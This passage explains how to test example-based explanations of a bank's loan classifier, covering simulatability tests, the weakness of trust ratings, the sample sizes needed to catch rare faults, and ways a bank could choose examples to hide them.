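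Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a further problem with language models. They asked the models to predict text classifiers' outputs, half of which were wrong. On several datasets, a language model given only a task description and the class names was right more than 70% of the time. It could do this by solving the task itself and making some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding examples or explanations often left its answers unchanged.

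Hiding the class names created another shortcut. The highest-scoring explanation revealed which hidden label stood for which class but contained nothing about how the classifier worked. A bank that uses a language model to test its examples should therefore include one run without examples and another with an uninformative explanation that gives away the labels. It should use several language models and many cases that the classifier gets wrong. If a set passes, the bank still needs to test it with people.

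#### A test for the reviewer's ten applications

The bank could divide its staff into three groups. One sees the ten chosen applications, one sees ten random applications, and one sees none. Everyone then predicts the classifier's decisions on the same 40 new applications, of which it approved half and refused half. Half the approvals and half the refusals should have turned out to be wrong, so that staff can't do well just by knowing who would repay a loan.

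A balanced test measures understanding but not everyday accuracy. Someone who correctly predicts 90% of approvals and 50% of refusals scores 70% on the test. If the classifier approves 90% of ordinary applicants, the same person would correctly predict 86% of its decisions on them. The bank should report both figures.

The test also needs enough people. Hase and Bansal had about 180 to 290 responses for each method in each test, which gave intervals of roughly ±8 to ±12 points. Halving the intervals would take about four times as many responses.

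### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much quicker than testing whether they can predict what the model will do. Karolczak and Stefanowski observe that human evaluations are rare and often rely on satisfaction instead of performance. For example, participants in the study of *ProDG* (2026), a method for generating prototypes, rated from 1 to 5 how closely each prototype resembled an image. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), participants judged whether a heart recording was a good example of the predicted diagnosis. These judgments can expose confusing or unconvincing prototypes, but they don't measure whether anyone can predict the model's behavior.

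The available evidence suggests people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so there was no clear relationship. The combined explanation was among the best rated on both datasets but did not clearly improve predictions.

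Ratings can also miss a real benefit. Ford and Keane's participants judged predictions more accurately with typical examples, but did not find those examples significantly more helpful or trust the system more. Both groups gave higher helpfulness ratings when the classifier was right, which suggests that people partly rate the prediction rather than the explanation.

In Baer and colleagues' study, ratings correlated with predictive accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If the same holds for the bank, it can't use ratings to check whether its explanation is correct. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest instead measuring whether an explanation makes people suspicious when the model is wrong.

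### What ten examples miss

Suppose the classifier does something dangerous with 1% of applications. The chance that ten random applications include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read 299, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. The table gives the same figures for other frequencies:

| Frequency of the behaviour | Chance that ten random cases show it | Random cases needed for a 95% chance |
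|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,995 |

The figures assume a large pool and a reader who recognises the behaviour when she sees it. If a fault affects 26% of applications, a random sample of ten will still contain no example of it about 5% of the time, so a reviewer who sees no fault in ten can rule out only very common faults.

A set chosen for typicality may do worse than a random one. If the 1% of applications that show the fault are scattered among ordinary ones, or lie too far from the main groups, the algorithm may leave them out every time, and rerunning it on the same pool will not help. Random selection gives each reviewer a new chance to see the fault. If ten reviewers each read a different random ten applications, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees it.

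If a failure too rare to appear in ten examples could change the bank's decision to use the classifier, the bank should search for such failures separately. Most uses where a single mistake can do serious harm need this search. So does any system that people may try to exploit, because a rare flaw can become common once applicants learn about it.

The search can cover far more cases than a person can read. If the bank can describe a possible fault, such as approving applications with an empty income field, a program can check all 5,000 applications for it and create test cases the pool lacks. The program can also list decisions that differ from those on nearly identical applications, or that change when one irrelevant detail changes. People then read only the suspicious cases. The bank should label what it finds as exceptions and use a random sample to estimate how common they are.

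### Choosing examples to flatter the model

A bank that wants its classifier to look good does not have to invent examples. Suppose the classifier treats self-employed applicants badly. The bank could hide this through choices that each sound reasonable:

- **The pool.** It could leave out "incomplete" applications, which might remove many self-employed people and also the approval with no income filled in.
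- **The similarity measure.** It could leave out employment status or use a wide kernel, so that self-employed applicants seem well represented by employed ones.
- **The budget.** It could stop just before the first embarrassing example. On the six points, facility location picks 1, 10 and then 30, so a budget of two keeps 30 out.

Random selection is open to abuse too. Suppose the classifier makes an obvious mistake on 20% of applications. A random set of ten applications will include none of these mistakes about 11% of the time. If the bank draws 20 such sets, it has about a 90% chance of getting at least one without any. It could then show the reviewer only that set and truthfully say that a computer picked the examples at random.

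A varied set can make the deception more convincing, since people in one of the DIVINE studies trusted the same classifier more when they saw varied examples. To let a reader check the selection, the bank should disclose:

- where the pool came from, the dates it covers, and how many applications the bank removed for each reason
- the criterion, the similarity measure and its width, and any weights
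- the budget, and the next five examples the algorithm would have picked
- the counts for each example (cases represented and matching decisions), and the number of applications that no example represents
- the seed, which is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and how many selections the bank tried

A seed is useful only if the bank could not choose it after seeing the results, so the bank should fix the pool and the method before the reviewer supplies the seed. The reviewer should also be able to draw ten random applications of her own, because the bank cannot prepare for those. Neither step will detect whether the bank filtered its records before creating the pool, so someone should compare the size of the pool with an independent count of applications.

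Openness can conflict with privacy. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that showing real people's records as prototypes can help outsiders work out whose data was used to train the model. They suggest artificial prototypes with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but a reader could not look these up in the pool. A bank could instead publish the method and the counts, and give an independent auditor confidential access to the full records.

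### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The set scores well on its own criterion but no better than random sets on fidelity | The similarity measure describes the applicants, not the classifier's decisions |
| Fidelity is high but coverage is low | The examples are extreme cases on the correct side of the boundary |
| Fidelity is high overall but low for refusals | Approvals dominate the pool |
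| Different cases appear in each resample, but the predictions agree | Near-duplicates are replacing one another, which is harmless |
| Predictions or reasons change between resamples | The budget is too small, the pool is too small or the local explanations are unstable |
| The set contains the planted fault, but readers miss it | The display does not show the reasons for the decisions, or shows too many features |
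| The set never contains the planted fault | The fault is too rare, or the selection ignores the classifier's outputs |
| Fidelity is high, but people predict no better than with random examples | People cannot see which example a new case resembles |
| People like the set but predict badly | The examples are persuasive without being informative |
| Every example looks good, but complaints continue | The pool leaves out the affected applicants, the failures are rare, or someone chose the set to hide them |
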